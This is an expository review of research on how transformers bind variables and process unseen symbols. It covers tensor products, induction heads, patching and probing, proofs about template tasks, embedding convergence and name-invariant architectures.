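# How transformers bind variables and process abstract symbols internally

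## What variable binding is and how it is studied inside a transformer

Variable binding is the ability to keep track of which value belongs to which variable, or which attribute belongs to which entity. Programming languages have this ability by design, but transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, have no built-in table of names and values. They can still answer questions about who lives where or what value a variable holds, so they must learn some way to do this during training. Researchers look for that mechanism in the weights and activations of trained models. They also want to know whether it works with any names or only with names used in familiar ways.

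### The binding problem

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, illustrate the problem with two sentences of the same form, one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and the other that Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The question is which city Bob lives in, and the answer is Bangkok.

If a model stored only the set of words in the text, it would have Alice, Bob, France and Thailand, plus the words that the two sentences share. Swapping the countries, so that Alice goes with Thailand and Bob with France, leaves this set unchanged but changes the right answer to Paris. The model would have to give the same answer to both texts, so it would get at least one wrong.

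A model can store in its weights (the numbers that training fixes) that Paris is the capital of France. But more training on facts would not help it pair Bob with Thailand, because the next text may pair Bob with any country. As Feng and Steinhardt point out, the pairing has to be in the activations, the numbers that the model computes afresh for each text.

A small program shows the same problem without the geography:

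```
a = 3
b = 7
#b:
```

The last line queries the value of b, and the answer is 7. The answer stays the same if a and b are renamed to q and m on every line, or if they are swapped on every line. If they are swapped in the two assignments but not in the query, the answer becomes 3. In general, let $\pi$ be a one-to-one renaming of the variables, applied on every line, $x$ a program and $f(x)$ its correct answer. If the answer is a number, renaming must leave it unchanged, so $f(\pi(x)) = f(x)$. If the answer is a variable name, it must be renamed too, so $f(\pi(x)) = \pi(f(x))$.

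These equations describe only outputs, so a model could satisfy both with a separate routine for every letter of the alphabet. Content independence is a stronger condition. It requires a mechanism to work the same way whatever names or tokens fill the roles, and correct answers alone cannot establish that it does.

Programs can also make one variable refer to another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, use 17-line programs with the letters a to z as variables and single digits as values. Answering a query for w may require following w = j, j = k and k = 2 among other, irrelevant assignments. Finding a variable's value, through such a chain if necessary, is called dereferencing and requires binding at every step.

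### The older dispute about symbols in networks

A conventional computer binds a variable to a value by storing the value at a memory address that the variable stands for. The same operations then work for any value. Long before transformers, researchers debated whether a neural network could do anything equivalent.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the "connectionist" models of the time, which were networks of simple connected units, were the wrong theory of the mind. Their main evidence was that thought is systematic. For example, someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Classical theories explain this easily, since both thoughts consist of the same symbols in different arrangements. A network that represents a thought as a set of active features has trouble keeping track of which features belong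 together, as in the Alice and Bob example. The features John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient fit the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, but they fit the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary equally well.

Fodor and Pylyshyn calculate that adding a feature for each whole combination, such as being the one who loves Mary, would make the number of basic features approach the number of sentences in the language. They accepted that a network can implement a classical symbol system, but denied that a network with structured symbols would be an alternative to the classical theory. A binding mechanism inside a transformer would therefore not refute them, because a classicist could reply that training has built a symbol system out of network parts.

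*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes a way to bind variables to values using vectors. A vector $r$ represents each role (a variable), and a vector $f$ represents its filler (the variable's value). Multiplying every component of $f$ by every component of $r$ binds the two, producing a grid of products called the tensor product, $f \otimes r$. The grids for all the pairs are then added together.

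For a small example, let Alice and Bob be the roles, with vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), and let France and Thailand be the fillers, with vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The text about the two capitals becomes:

```
France ⊗ Alice     Thailand ⊗ Bob      sum

    1  0               3  3            4  3
    2  0       +       1  1      =     3  1
```

Swapping the countries gives a different sum, with rows (4, 1) and (3, 2). Adding the four word vectors would instead give the same total for both texts. Multiplying the original grid by an "unbinding" vector, whose product with Bob's vector is 1 and with Alice's is 0, recovers Bob's country. Here the unbinding vector is (0, 1), and the result is (3, 1), which is exactly Thailand's vector.

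Smolensky proved that this recovery is always exact if each role has a single filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Having n independent role vectors requires at least n dimensions. A cruder method uses Bob's own vector for the lookup. In the example it returns (7, 4), which is twice Thailand plus once France. The more similar two roles are, the more the wrong filler contributes to the result. Bindings can also be lost if the roles are poorly chosen. For example, if the only roles are "first in the pair" and "second in the pair", the pairs ab and cd have the same sum as ad and cb. Tensor products therefore show that vectors can represent bindings, given suitable roles, but they don't establish what a trained network does.

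The psychologist Gary Marcus focused instead on how learners handle items they have never met. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus and colleagues (1999) played infants two minutes of three-syllable sentences. Some infants heard only the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and others only ABB, as in "ga ti ti". The test sentences used only new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern, and average attention was 9.0 seconds for the unfamiliar pattern and 6.3 for the familiar one. Statistics about which syllable follows which could not explain this, since every transition in the test was new. In simulations, a simple recurrent network (a standard language-learning model of the period) could not tell the two patterns apart. The network adjusts its connection weights for each word independently,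 so nothing it learns about "ga" carries over to "wo".

The finding about infants is now in serious doubt. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment with the original recordings and 96 infants and found no difference in looking time. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, then tested 839 infants in 30 laboratories and reported strong evidence of no effect. The design is still valid as a test for machines, because ABA and ABB are rules about sameness between positions, and a system that follows them on new items cannot be relying on what it knows about the items.

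### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after any layer as the embedding plus everything that layer and the earlier ones have added.

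Layers add to the residual stream and seldom erase from it, so information that one layer writes to some of the stream's dimensions can stay there for a much later layer to read. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares these dimensions to memory. In the model that Wu and colleagues trained, the stream has 512 dimensions at each position and passes through 12 layers.

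Layers contain two kinds of components. Multilayer perceptrons transform the vector at each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions, and so any binding between distant words has to go through them at some point. A head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ at each position by three learned matrices:

- the query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, which encodes what position $i$ is searching for
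- the key, $k_i = W_K x_i$, against which the head compares the queries of other positions
- the value, $v_i = W_V x_i$, which is the content that the head can carry away (a technical term, with no special link to the value of a variable)

The head scores each earlier position $j$ by dividing the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ by a constant that depends on the head's size. The softmax function converts these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the head adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$. After the last layer, the unembedding, which has one vector per token in the vocabulary, converts the final state into a score for each possible next token.

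Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies. Binding depends on this separation, which lets a head use a name to find a position and copy something else from it, such as the number that goes with the name.

### Induction heads

The best-understood example of such a lookup is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It is part of a circuit, a set of model components that together carry out a task. Take a text in which the token m occurs once, followed by 7, and later occurs again at the end. The circuit works in two steps:

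1. In an early layer, a "previous token" head at the position of 7 attends one place back and writes into the residual stream there that the preceding token was m.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second m forms a query for positions whose preceding token was m. The key at 7 matches. The head attends to 7, copies it, and so raises the score of 7 as the next token.

One layer is not enough because, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the 7 and the second m have no information in common until the first head has run. They trained a two-layer transformer without multilayer perceptrons on a labelling task and read the mechanism off its weights. In the second layer, the table of match scores between tokens was close to diagonal, with each token scoring high against itself and low against all others.

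Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) identify these heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by running a model on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. Word statistics don't help predict random tokens, so a head that predicts the repetition must be using the context. The rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". They also argue that induction heads account for most of what models learn from context. They have strong causal evidence for this in small models made only of attention layers, but mainly correlational evidence in large models.

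Induction heads alone do not solve the binding problem, because the token after a name may not be its value. In the line b = 7, the token after b is the equals sign, and the token after "Alice" is "lives". A model needs another way to connect a name with a value that is not next to it. Researchers have proposed several components for this kind of task, including binding vectors, which mark an entity and its attribute as a pair, and symbol abstraction heads, whose output represents a token's role in a pattern.

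The induction head shows what content-independence can mean. It must use the identity of m to find the earlier m, but it does not need anything the model learned about m in training, such as which words usually come near it or what kind of thing it refers to. The head can use a token's identity without relying on its learned meaning, even though both reach it in the same embedding vector. A head can also match tokens partly by learned meaning. Olsson and colleagues describe "fuzzy" induction, in which a head matches tokens that are merely similar, such as the same word in two languages.

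### Patching and probing

Muşat and colleagues worked out the mechanism by inspecting the weights, which nobody can do except in very small models. In larger models, researchers experiment on the activations. In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, they replace part of a model's internal state with the corresponding state from another input and see how the output changes.

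Wu and colleagues studied how a model handles programs like b = 8, q = b, z = q when asked for the value of z. They ran the model on the original program and on a copy with the 8 replaced by another number, such as 3. Then they repeated the first run but overwrote the residual stream at one position and layer with the corresponding vector from the second run. If the output changes from 8 to 3, the residual stream at that position and layer carries the number used to produce the answer. Repeating the swap at every position and layer shows the path the number takes through the model.

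The map shows where the number travels, but not how the model picked the right line of the program. To study that, an experimenter has to change the pairing while keeping the names and values the same. When Feng and Steinhardt replace the activations of one word, they hold the rest of the context fixed, so that any effect comes from what those activations store and not from changes they cause in later words of the context.

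When replacing activations leaves the answer unchanged, the result is harder to interpret. Feng and Steinhardt take it to mean that those activations play no causal role in the task. That seems right if the model stores the information in only one place, but if there is a second copy elsewhere, replacing the first may not change the answer even though the model normally uses it. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that an analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss others.

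A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a piece of information from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could collect thousands of texts like the one about Alice and Bob, with people and countries paired at random, record the residual stream vector at each country, and train a classifier to predict the person paired with that country. Success on new texts shows only that the vector contains the pairing, because the model may answer the question without using that part of the vector. Barez and colleagues therefore count probing as evidence of what is decodable, and as evidence about mechanism only when it is combined with an intervention. The classifier should also be simple, because a powerful one might compute the pairing itself from scattered clues.

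### Three ways to change the names

Studies often describe a mechanism as "abstract" or "symbolic" because it survives a change of names. How much this proves depends on the names.

The mildest change is to reassign names, so that tokens familiar from training get new roles at random in each text. Wu and colleagues use letters this way in their programs. Since b may be 7 in one program and 2 in the next, the model cannot answer correctly by linking each letter to a fixed number, so success shows that it binds in context. Success does not show whether one mechanism handles all the letters, because the model saw each of the 26 many times in training and could have learned 26 similar routines.

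Unseen tokens, which never occurred in training and serve as names only at test time, close that gap. They play the same role as the syllables "wo" and "fe". The model cannot have learned a routine specific to such a token, so success means that the lookup works on a vector with no history of use. Failure is ambiguous, because the model might find the right token but be unable to produce it, since that token's unembedding vector has had no useful training either. Strictly unseen tokens are also hard to find for a large pretrained model, whose training text is vast, so the test is easiest to run on small models with a controlled vocabulary.

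Misleading names are familiar words whose ordinary meaning conflicts with their role in the text. A program might set minimum = 9 and maximum = 2 and then query minimum. The correct answer is 9, but the model's learned associations with the word favor 2. A wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the lookup failed. Elhage and colleagues show that every transformer has a direct path from embedding to unembedding that encodes associations such as "Obama" after "Barack", regardless of the rest of the text. The final scores sum the contributions from all paths, so a content-independent circuit could retrieve the 9 correctly and still be outweighed by learned associations. A model with no such circuit could give the same wrong answer, and only an intervention on the model's internal state can distinguish the two cases.

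## Mathematical results on symbols never seen in training

A proof can cover all unseen tokens, including those that no experiment has tested. Proofs so far show that transformers can learn to classify texts that contain new symbols but have trouble giving a new symbol as the answer. Standard training also makes new symbols resemble one another, so a text with several of them is harder than a text with one.

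### Template tasks

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of problems called template tasks. A template is a string of ordinary tokens and wildcards, which are placeholders written as Greek letters. A substitution map replaces each wildcard with a token that is not already in the template, and different wildcards must get different tokens. For example, the template ααβST matches QQRST. It does not match QQQST, where α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, where β would be S.

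Each template has a label that does not depend on the tokens filling the wildcards. Two templates can describe a small variable-binding task:

```
α = 1; β = -1; print(α)     label: +1
α = 1; β = -1; print(β)     label: -1
```

The experimenter makes each training example by picking a template at random and filling in its wildcards. The test programs use only variable names that never occurred in training. An even simpler task has the templates αα, labelled +1, and αβ, labelled −1, so the model must learn to tell whether two symbols are the same. The ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus and colleagues played to infants also make a template task.

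### Classifying texts with new symbols

When the label is a number, as in these examples, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn any template task well enough to handle unseen tokens. Let $x$ be any string that matches a template $z$, let $f_*(z)$ be the correct label and let $\hat f(x)$ be the model's prediction after training on $n$ examples. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta - e^{-cn}$,

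$$|\hat f(x) - f_*(z)| \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}}$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants that depend on the task and the model but not on $n$ or $\rho$. The quantity $\rho$ measures the diversity of the data. To find it, take the token that is most likely to appear as a substitute in some template, and divide 1 by that probability. If a template has two wildcards and fills them evenly from 1,000 names, each name appears in one example out of 500, so $\rho$ is 500. Using 4,000 names instead would halve the second term of the bound. More examples with the same 1,000 names would shrink only the first term.

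The proof treats the trained model's prediction for a new string as depending on how similar that string is to each training example. Suppose the model was trained on AA and BB with label +1 and AB with label −1, along with many other pairs, and is now given CC. Since CC shares no tokens with most training examples, its similarity to them can depend only on whether the two symbols in each pair match. CC's similarities to the training data are therefore nearly the same as AA's, and the model predicts roughly the average label of the examples with two equal symbols.

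This works only if the model's measure of similarity is sensitive to patterns. A plain multilayer perceptron, without attention, in effect compares two strings position by position. CC matches neither BB nor AB at any position, so it is equally dissimilar to both. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that such networks fail on unseen symbols however much data they get. They conclude that Marcus's criticism holds for these older networks but not for transformers.

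Attention helps because it compares positions within the same string. If the rows of a matrix $X$ represent the tokens, with a single 1 in each row marking which token it is, then $XX^T$ is a table of which positions hold equal tokens:

```
CC:   1  1        CD:   1  0
      1  1              0  1
```

The table is the same for AA as for CC, and for any other pair of equal symbols. An ordinary head computes its attention scores as $XW_KW_Q^TX^T$, so it has to learn a product $W_KW_Q^T$ that extracts this information. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest replacing the product with $W_KW_Q^T + aI$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $a$ is a trainable number. This adds $aXX^T$ to the scores. Raising $a$ can direct more attention to matching tokens, including tokens never seen in training. In experiments, the change cut the data needed for several template tasks by about a factor of ten.

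The theorem applies to an idealized model with one layer and unlimited width. Only the final layer is trained, while all other weights keep their random starting values. The proof also uses a cosine activation function, unlike ordinary transformers, and requires that no string match two templates. Small transformers with all their weights trained also got better at unseen names as the training data grew. Training only the last layer worked too, but required more examples and more passes through them.

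### Copying a new symbol

To print a variable's value, a model often has to output a symbol rather than a number. In the simplest such task, the template is α and the label is also α, so the model only has to repeat its input. For example, it might train on A, B and C and then have to output D when given D.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single attention layer and very high-dimensional embeddings learns almost nothing useful, at the start of training, about a token that is absent from the training data. If the learning rates keep the initial improvement on the training tokens bounded, the initial rate of improvement on the unseen token goes to zero as the embedding dimension goes to infinity.

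The reason is that random embeddings overlap less in higher dimensions. With a one-token input, all attention goes to that token, so copying depends only on the value-output product $W_VW_O^T$. Training on a token with embedding $e$ changes this product roughly in the direction $ee^T$, which makes the model better at turning $e$ into $e$. The benefit to another token with embedding $u$ is proportional to $(e \cdot u)^2$, which averages $1/d$ for random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. Training on 100 tokens in 200 dimensions would give an unseen token a total boost of about 0.5, compared with about 1.5 for each training token. In 10,000 dimensions the figures would be about 0.01 and 1.01, so the larger model learns to copy each training token almost separately.

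Replacing the value-output product with $W_VW_O^T + bI$, where $b$ is another trainable number, solves this. The head adds $b$ times the attended token's embedding to its output. Training on A, B and C raises $b$, and the same $b$ works for D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that performance on the unseen token then improves from the start, even in very high dimensions. They also added both $a$ and $b$ to every head of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on Wikipedia text. This added 288 parameters to a model of 117 million, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger of two datasets.

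The failure theorem covers only the very start of training, in a one-layer model that uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. It does not rule out that a deeper transformer eventually learns to copy. Tests of copying also use different definitions of a new symbol. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) trains a two-layer model on 64 tokens that occur with very unequal frequencies, then tests it on the same tokens at equal frequencies, so some of the tokens are rare in training but none is unseen.

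### A symbol processor built by hand

Difficulty in learning to copy does not mean that a transformer cannot copy. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, set the weights themselves instead of training them. Their network gets one example of a transformation and must apply it to new material. In an adapted version of one of their prompts, the example turns a passive sentence into a logical formula:

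```
the program was translated by a compiler  ->  translated ( a compiler , the program )
my dog was chased by some cat             ->  ?
```

The network first identifies the template. "Was" and "by" occur in both sentences, so it treats them as fixed and everything between them as slots. It then matches words in the example sentence with words in the example formula to see where each slot goes. The brackets and the comma match nothing in the sentence, so they must be fixed parts of the formula. Finally, it labels the new sentence by position, since whatever comes after "by" belongs in the same slot as before.

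| Slot | Example | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| x | the program | my dog |
| V | translated | chased |
| y | a compiler | some cat |

The formula has the slots in the order V, y, x. The network now writes the answer one word at a time:

1. It looks up which slot comes first in the example formula, finds V, and copies the word in slot V of the new sentence, "chased".
2. An opening bracket comes next in the example formula. The new sentence has no bracket, so the network copies it from the example.
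3. Slot y is next, and its first word in the new sentence is "some". The network then finds "some" in the sentence and copies the word after it, "cat", just as an induction head would.
4. Slot y has no more words. The network copies the comma and then writes "my" and "dog" from slot x.
5. The word after "dog" in the sentence is "was", which lies outside slot x, so the network goes back to the example formula and copies the closing bracket.

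The result is "chased ( some cat , my dog )". Each layer carries out one rule with a condition and an action. The residual stream has a separate block of dimensions for each piece of information, such as the word, its slot and its position. Queries and keys check the condition by comparing blocks, and values carry out the action by writing to them. This is a simple case of the tensor products that Smolensky described in 1990, with slots and other properties as roles. Whether two words match depends only on whether their codes are equal, so the mechanism is content-independent.

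Smolensky and colleagues tested the network on 1,000 examples from each of four test sets, which included new symbols, longer slot values and more slots. The network got every example right. Transformers they trained from scratch reached 86% to nearly 100% accuracy on new examples similar to the training data, but less than 1% when the slots held symbols from a different set. The training data included those symbols in simple copying examples, so they were not strictly unseen.

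The hand-built network is not a standard transformer. Its attention selects exactly one perfectly matching position, it has no multilayer perceptrons, and one of its rules must look ahead to later words. The prompts are also restricted. For example, they cannot repeat a symbol within a sentence. Smolensky and colleagues also prove that networks of this type can compute anything a computer can, if they can repeat a block of layers as often as needed. They stress that their results concern what such networks can compute, not what training would produce.

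### Why new symbols become hard to tell apart

In the hand-built network, every symbol has a code unrelated to the others. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary training destroys this property for unseen tokens. The models it covers use a single vector as both a token's embedding and its unembedding. An unseen token starts with a random vector like any other, but training changes that vector even though the token never occurs.

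Weight decay, a common technique for keeping weights small, shrinks an unseen token's vector a little at every training step. The training objective also lowers the score of every token except the correct next one. Since an unseen token is never correct, the objective only pushes its vector away from the model's final states, and the push is similar for all unseen tokens.

Their Lemma 4.1 bounds the distance between the unembeddings of two such tokens. Let $D_t$ be this distance after $t$ steps of gradient descent with weight decay. Then

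$$D_{t+1} \le \bigl(1 - \eta_t(\lambda - r^2 p_t)\bigr)\, D_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, $r$ is the greatest possible length of the model's final state, and $p_t$ is the highest probability the model gives to either token on any training example. The two vectors must move closer together whenever $r^2p_t < \lambda$.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, $\eta_t = 0.1$, $r = 10$ and $p_t = 0.0001$. The factor is then $1 - 0.1 \times (0.1 - 0.01) = 0.991$. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 start about 1.41 apart, and after 500 steps with these values they are at most $0.991^{500} \times 1.41$, or about 0.015, apart. If $p_t$ were 0.01, the factor would be 1.09 and the lemma would no longer guarantee that the vectors move closer together. The condition therefore holds only once the model has learned that unseen tokens almost never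 come next. In a model with 1,024 dimensions, normalization typically gives the final state a length of about 32, so with $\lambda = 0.001$ the probability must be below about one in a million.

Vectors can become close without becoming indistinguishable. Two vectors that shrink toward zero get closer even if they keep pointing in different directions, and a transformer's normalization could restore the distance between them. Lazić and colleagues also measured directions, in models trained with AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, with 100 tokens held out. The vectors of the unseen tokens ended up pointing in much more similar directions than those of the seen tokens, especially in models that normalize the final state. This happened even without weight decay, where the lemma guarantees nothing. The shared push away from the final states is a plausible cause, but the lemma does not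 prove it.

The convergence does little harm when a text contains only one new symbol, since that symbol still differs from all the familiar ones. But if a rule contains two new symbols with nearly equal vectors, as in "if U1 then U2", the model can barely distinguish the rule from "if U1 then U1" or "if U2 then U1".

### Experiments with logic problems

Lazić and colleagues tested possible remedies on problems of this kind. Each problem lists up to 40 if-then rules and some facts, and the model must decide whether another statement follows. It writes out its reasoning step by step before answering, so it has to copy names as well as recognize them. The models had 10 layers and 60 to 75 million parameters. Their training problems used 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 different names, each a single token. The test sets had 2,048 problems and used familiar names, a new name only for the statement to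 be decided, or new names throughout. Half of the statements were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

One remedy, copy attention, develops the $bI$ idea by adding heads near the end of the model that pass on the original embeddings of the tokens they attend to. A new symbol can then reach the output without going through all the layers in between. The other remedies addressed the convergence of the vectors, either by freezing all embeddings at their random starting values or by resetting them to new random values every 100 steps.

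All the models did well with familiar names. With new names, the outcomes were as follows:

| Embeddings | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | Fails with even one new name | Handles one new name after training on 9,600 names; fails when all names are new |
| Frozen | Works | Works, with higher accuracy or fewer training names |
| Reset throughout training | Works with enough training names | Works |
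| Reset for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Works except with 150 training names |

The standard model fails by leaving the new name out of its written reasoning or replacing it with a familiar one, so it usually answers "no" when the right answer is "yes". Copy attention fixes this but is not enough when all the names are new, which fits the explanation that their vectors have converged. Early in training, all the copy-attention models with 600 or more names could copy a single new name, but only the model with 9,600 names kept this ability.

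The most reliable approach combined copy attention, many training names and embeddings that were frozen or reset. In the last row of the table, the vectors of unseen tokens converged again after the resets stopped, to a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Convergence makes the task harder, but the models with copy attention still distinguished the new names, apparently because their attention was sharp enough to pick up small differences.

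Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) introduced embedding resets in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* to make models easier to adapt to new languages, whose tokens they had not seen. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) applied the method to arbitrary new tokens. They took copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, saved at different stages of training and gave them sentences of the form "The ... is ..." with random vectors in place of the noun and the adjective. A probe used the model's activations to tell the noun from the adjective. Its accuracy peaked early in training and fell to chance by the end. The same ability also faded in small models trained on a similar artificial task, but regularly resetting their embeddings preserved it.

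Lazić and colleagues argue that resets help because they prevent convergence. Convergence cannot be the only problem, because the vectors that Anand and colleagues put into BERT were freshly random and had no chance to converge. Anand and colleagues suggest a likelier cause in that case, which is that the rest of the network comes to rely on the information about each word in its trained embedding. Resets would also prevent this, because they keep erasing that information.

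Resetting or freezing the embeddings has a drawback, because language models benefit from storing information about words there. When Lazić and colleagues trained small models on ordinary web text, freezing the embeddings made predictions considerably worse, while copy attention made them slightly better. Anand and colleagues found a compromise by resetting the embeddings only during the first part of training. Their models then used memorized information for common tokens and context for rare or new ones. In the logic problems, however, this schedule worked only when combined with copy attention.

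### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

Large language models have few strictly unseen tokens, but Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has 99 that its developers set aside for later use. Lazić and colleagues compared the embeddings of these tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens. The table gives the average cosine similarity within each group.

| Model size (parameters) | Unused tokens | Ordinary tokens |
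|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The embeddings of the unused tokens are more alike in every model, but much less so in the larger ones. Lazić and colleagues also trained the smallest model further on logic problems. It took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy when the names were unused tokens, and under 500 when they were adjectives or letters. The similar embeddings may explain the slower learning, but the model had also already been trained on adjectives and letters. Giving the unused tokens fresh random embeddings before the extra training would help separate the two explanations.

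In practice, a name that is new to a language model is usually a new combination of familiar tokens, and convergence is not a problem for such names. Lazić and colleagues ran a small study of new names built from the 26 letters. The models handled new names well at the lengths they had trained on, but did worse on names one token longer. Some models cut the longer names short, and some confused names that began the same way.

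### Transformers that ignore names by design

Another approach is to build a model that cannot depend on which names a text uses. Two expressions are alpha-equivalent if they differ only in the names of their variables. In *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024) give each variable an embedding with a learned part shared by all variables and a random part that changes at every training step. The model can use the random part to tell variables apart but cannot attach any lasting meaning to it. New variables get new random parts. Renaming variables can still change the model's answer, because the answer can depend on the random draw.

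The Symbol-Invariant Transformer, which Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, describe, does have such a guarantee. It processes the text once for each variable, in parallel streams. Each stream marks its own variable as "this" and all the others as "other". For the program with a = 3, b = 7 and a query for b, the streams are:

```
stream for a:   this = 3     other = 7    #other:
stream for b:   other = 3    this = 7     #this:
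```

All streams use the same weights. With three or more variables, a single stream could not distinguish the "others" from one another, so the model also has attention layers that combine information from all streams. The model takes each variable's final score from that variable's own stream and averages the scores for ordinary tokens over all streams.

Işık and Li prove that renaming the variables in the input renames them in the output and changes nothing else. This is the condition $f(\pi(x)) = \pi(f(x))$ from the previous section, with $f$ now standing for the model. The condition holds because renaming only changes the order of the streams, each stream does the same computation as before, and an average does not depend on order. Because the streams share their weights, the model also meets the stronger requirement of content independence.

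One test of the Symbol-Invariant Transformer was finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. In one version of the training data, variables always appeared in the same order in the answers. A standard transformer trained on this data got 41.6% of ordinary test problems right, compared with 95.6% after normal training. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer got 98.0%. Its training formulas had at most five variables, but its best version reached 95% on a test set of longer formulas with up to ten variables.

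Işık and Li also measured alpha-covariance, which Işık and colleagues had introduced. It is 100% if a model gives the same answer under every renaming, once the names are changed back, and 0% if every renaming leads to a different answer. Their model always scored 100%, as the theorem requires, but alpha-covariance does not measure accuracy. With a tenth of the training data, the model still scored 100% but solved only 70.4% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of the problems but had an alpha-covariance of 1.0% on formulas with five variables, because many formulas have several correct solutions and it gave different ones for different names.

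The guarantee has practical limits. Someone has to specify which tokens are interchangeable, which is easy in logic but not in ordinary text, where a name may carry information. The computation needed for attention grows in proportion to the number of variables. Işık and Li tested at most ten, while a real program can have hundreds. The model also cannot introduce a variable that is missing from its input, because it has no stream for that variable.

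## Small transformers trained from scratch on symbolic tasks

Most of the proofs about unseen symbols apply to idealized models. Researchers can also train small, ordinary transformers on data they generate themselves, so they know every name, value and combination the model has seen. They can save copies of the model during training to find out when a mechanism appears and what came before it. Models trained this way learn to bind variables, but often only after learning shortcuts that involve no binding.

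### Following chains of assignments

Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 of their 17-line programs and used 450,000 of them for training. Finding the answer takes between one and four assignments, and all four lengths are equally common. The other assignments are distractors, some of which branch off from the chain that matters. The transformer has 37.8 million parameters, with eight attention heads in each of its 12 layers, and it saw no other text in training. Here is a shortened program of the same kind:

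```
a = 5
c = a
b = 8
q = b
d = c
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because z = q, q = b and b = 8.

The model learned the task in three phases. For the first 800 training steps its accuracy was about 12%, little better than guessing among ten digits, and it had learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56%. In this second phase the model relied on two shortcuts. It gave the number on the first line or, sometimes, the number on the second line if that line assigned one. In the program above it would tend to answer 5. Accuracy began rising again around step 14,000 and reached 99%, and it was over 99.9% when training ended at step 105,400. Five more runs from different random starting points went through the same phases.

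Answering with the first number works surprisingly often because the generator is more likely to extend long chains, and many of these start on the first line. That line always assigns a number, since there is no earlier variable to refer to.

The first-line shortcut would also pass a renaming test. Renaming every variable on every line leaves the first number in place, so the model's answer doesn't change. The condition $f(\pi(x)) = f(x)$ therefore holds even for a rule that ignores the variables completely. Only tests that change the queried variable, or which variable goes with which number, can reveal the shortcut.

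### The path of one value through the layers

To find the mechanism behind the final accuracy, Wu and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time, using copies of the programs in which the chain starts with a different number. They used only programs where the early-line shortcuts give the wrong answer. For the chain b = 8, q = b, z = q, the results imply that information takes the following route, where 6.5 means head 5 in layer 6.

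| Heads | Where the 8 arrives |
|---|---|
| 6.5 and, less strongly, 7.7 | the b in q = b |
| 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 | the q in z = q, then the z in the query |
| 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 | the final colon, where the model gives its answer |

The value moves forward through the program, from each assignment to the next place that uses the variable. When the model is asked for the value of z, the q in z = q already encodes the value 8, so the model does not have to go back to b.

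A head at the b in q = b can find the right number because the residual stream at the 8 in b = 8 contains both the number and the name of the variable to its left. Wu and colleagues found 10 dimensions that encode the number and 26 that encode the name. Swapping only the number dimensions with those from another program changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name dimensions did so in 87%. The residual stream therefore works somewhat like a computer's memory, with the name as the address and the number as the content.

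Head 8.3 takes part in two different steps of the chain, which suggests that the model uses the same kind of representation at each step. The model may still treat names differently, because with 26 dimensions for 26 letters, each letter could have its own direction, and a new name might have none. Wu and colleagues showed that the model had not memorized pairs by training another copy without 10% of the possible variable-number combinations. That copy handled the missing combinations as well as the rest.

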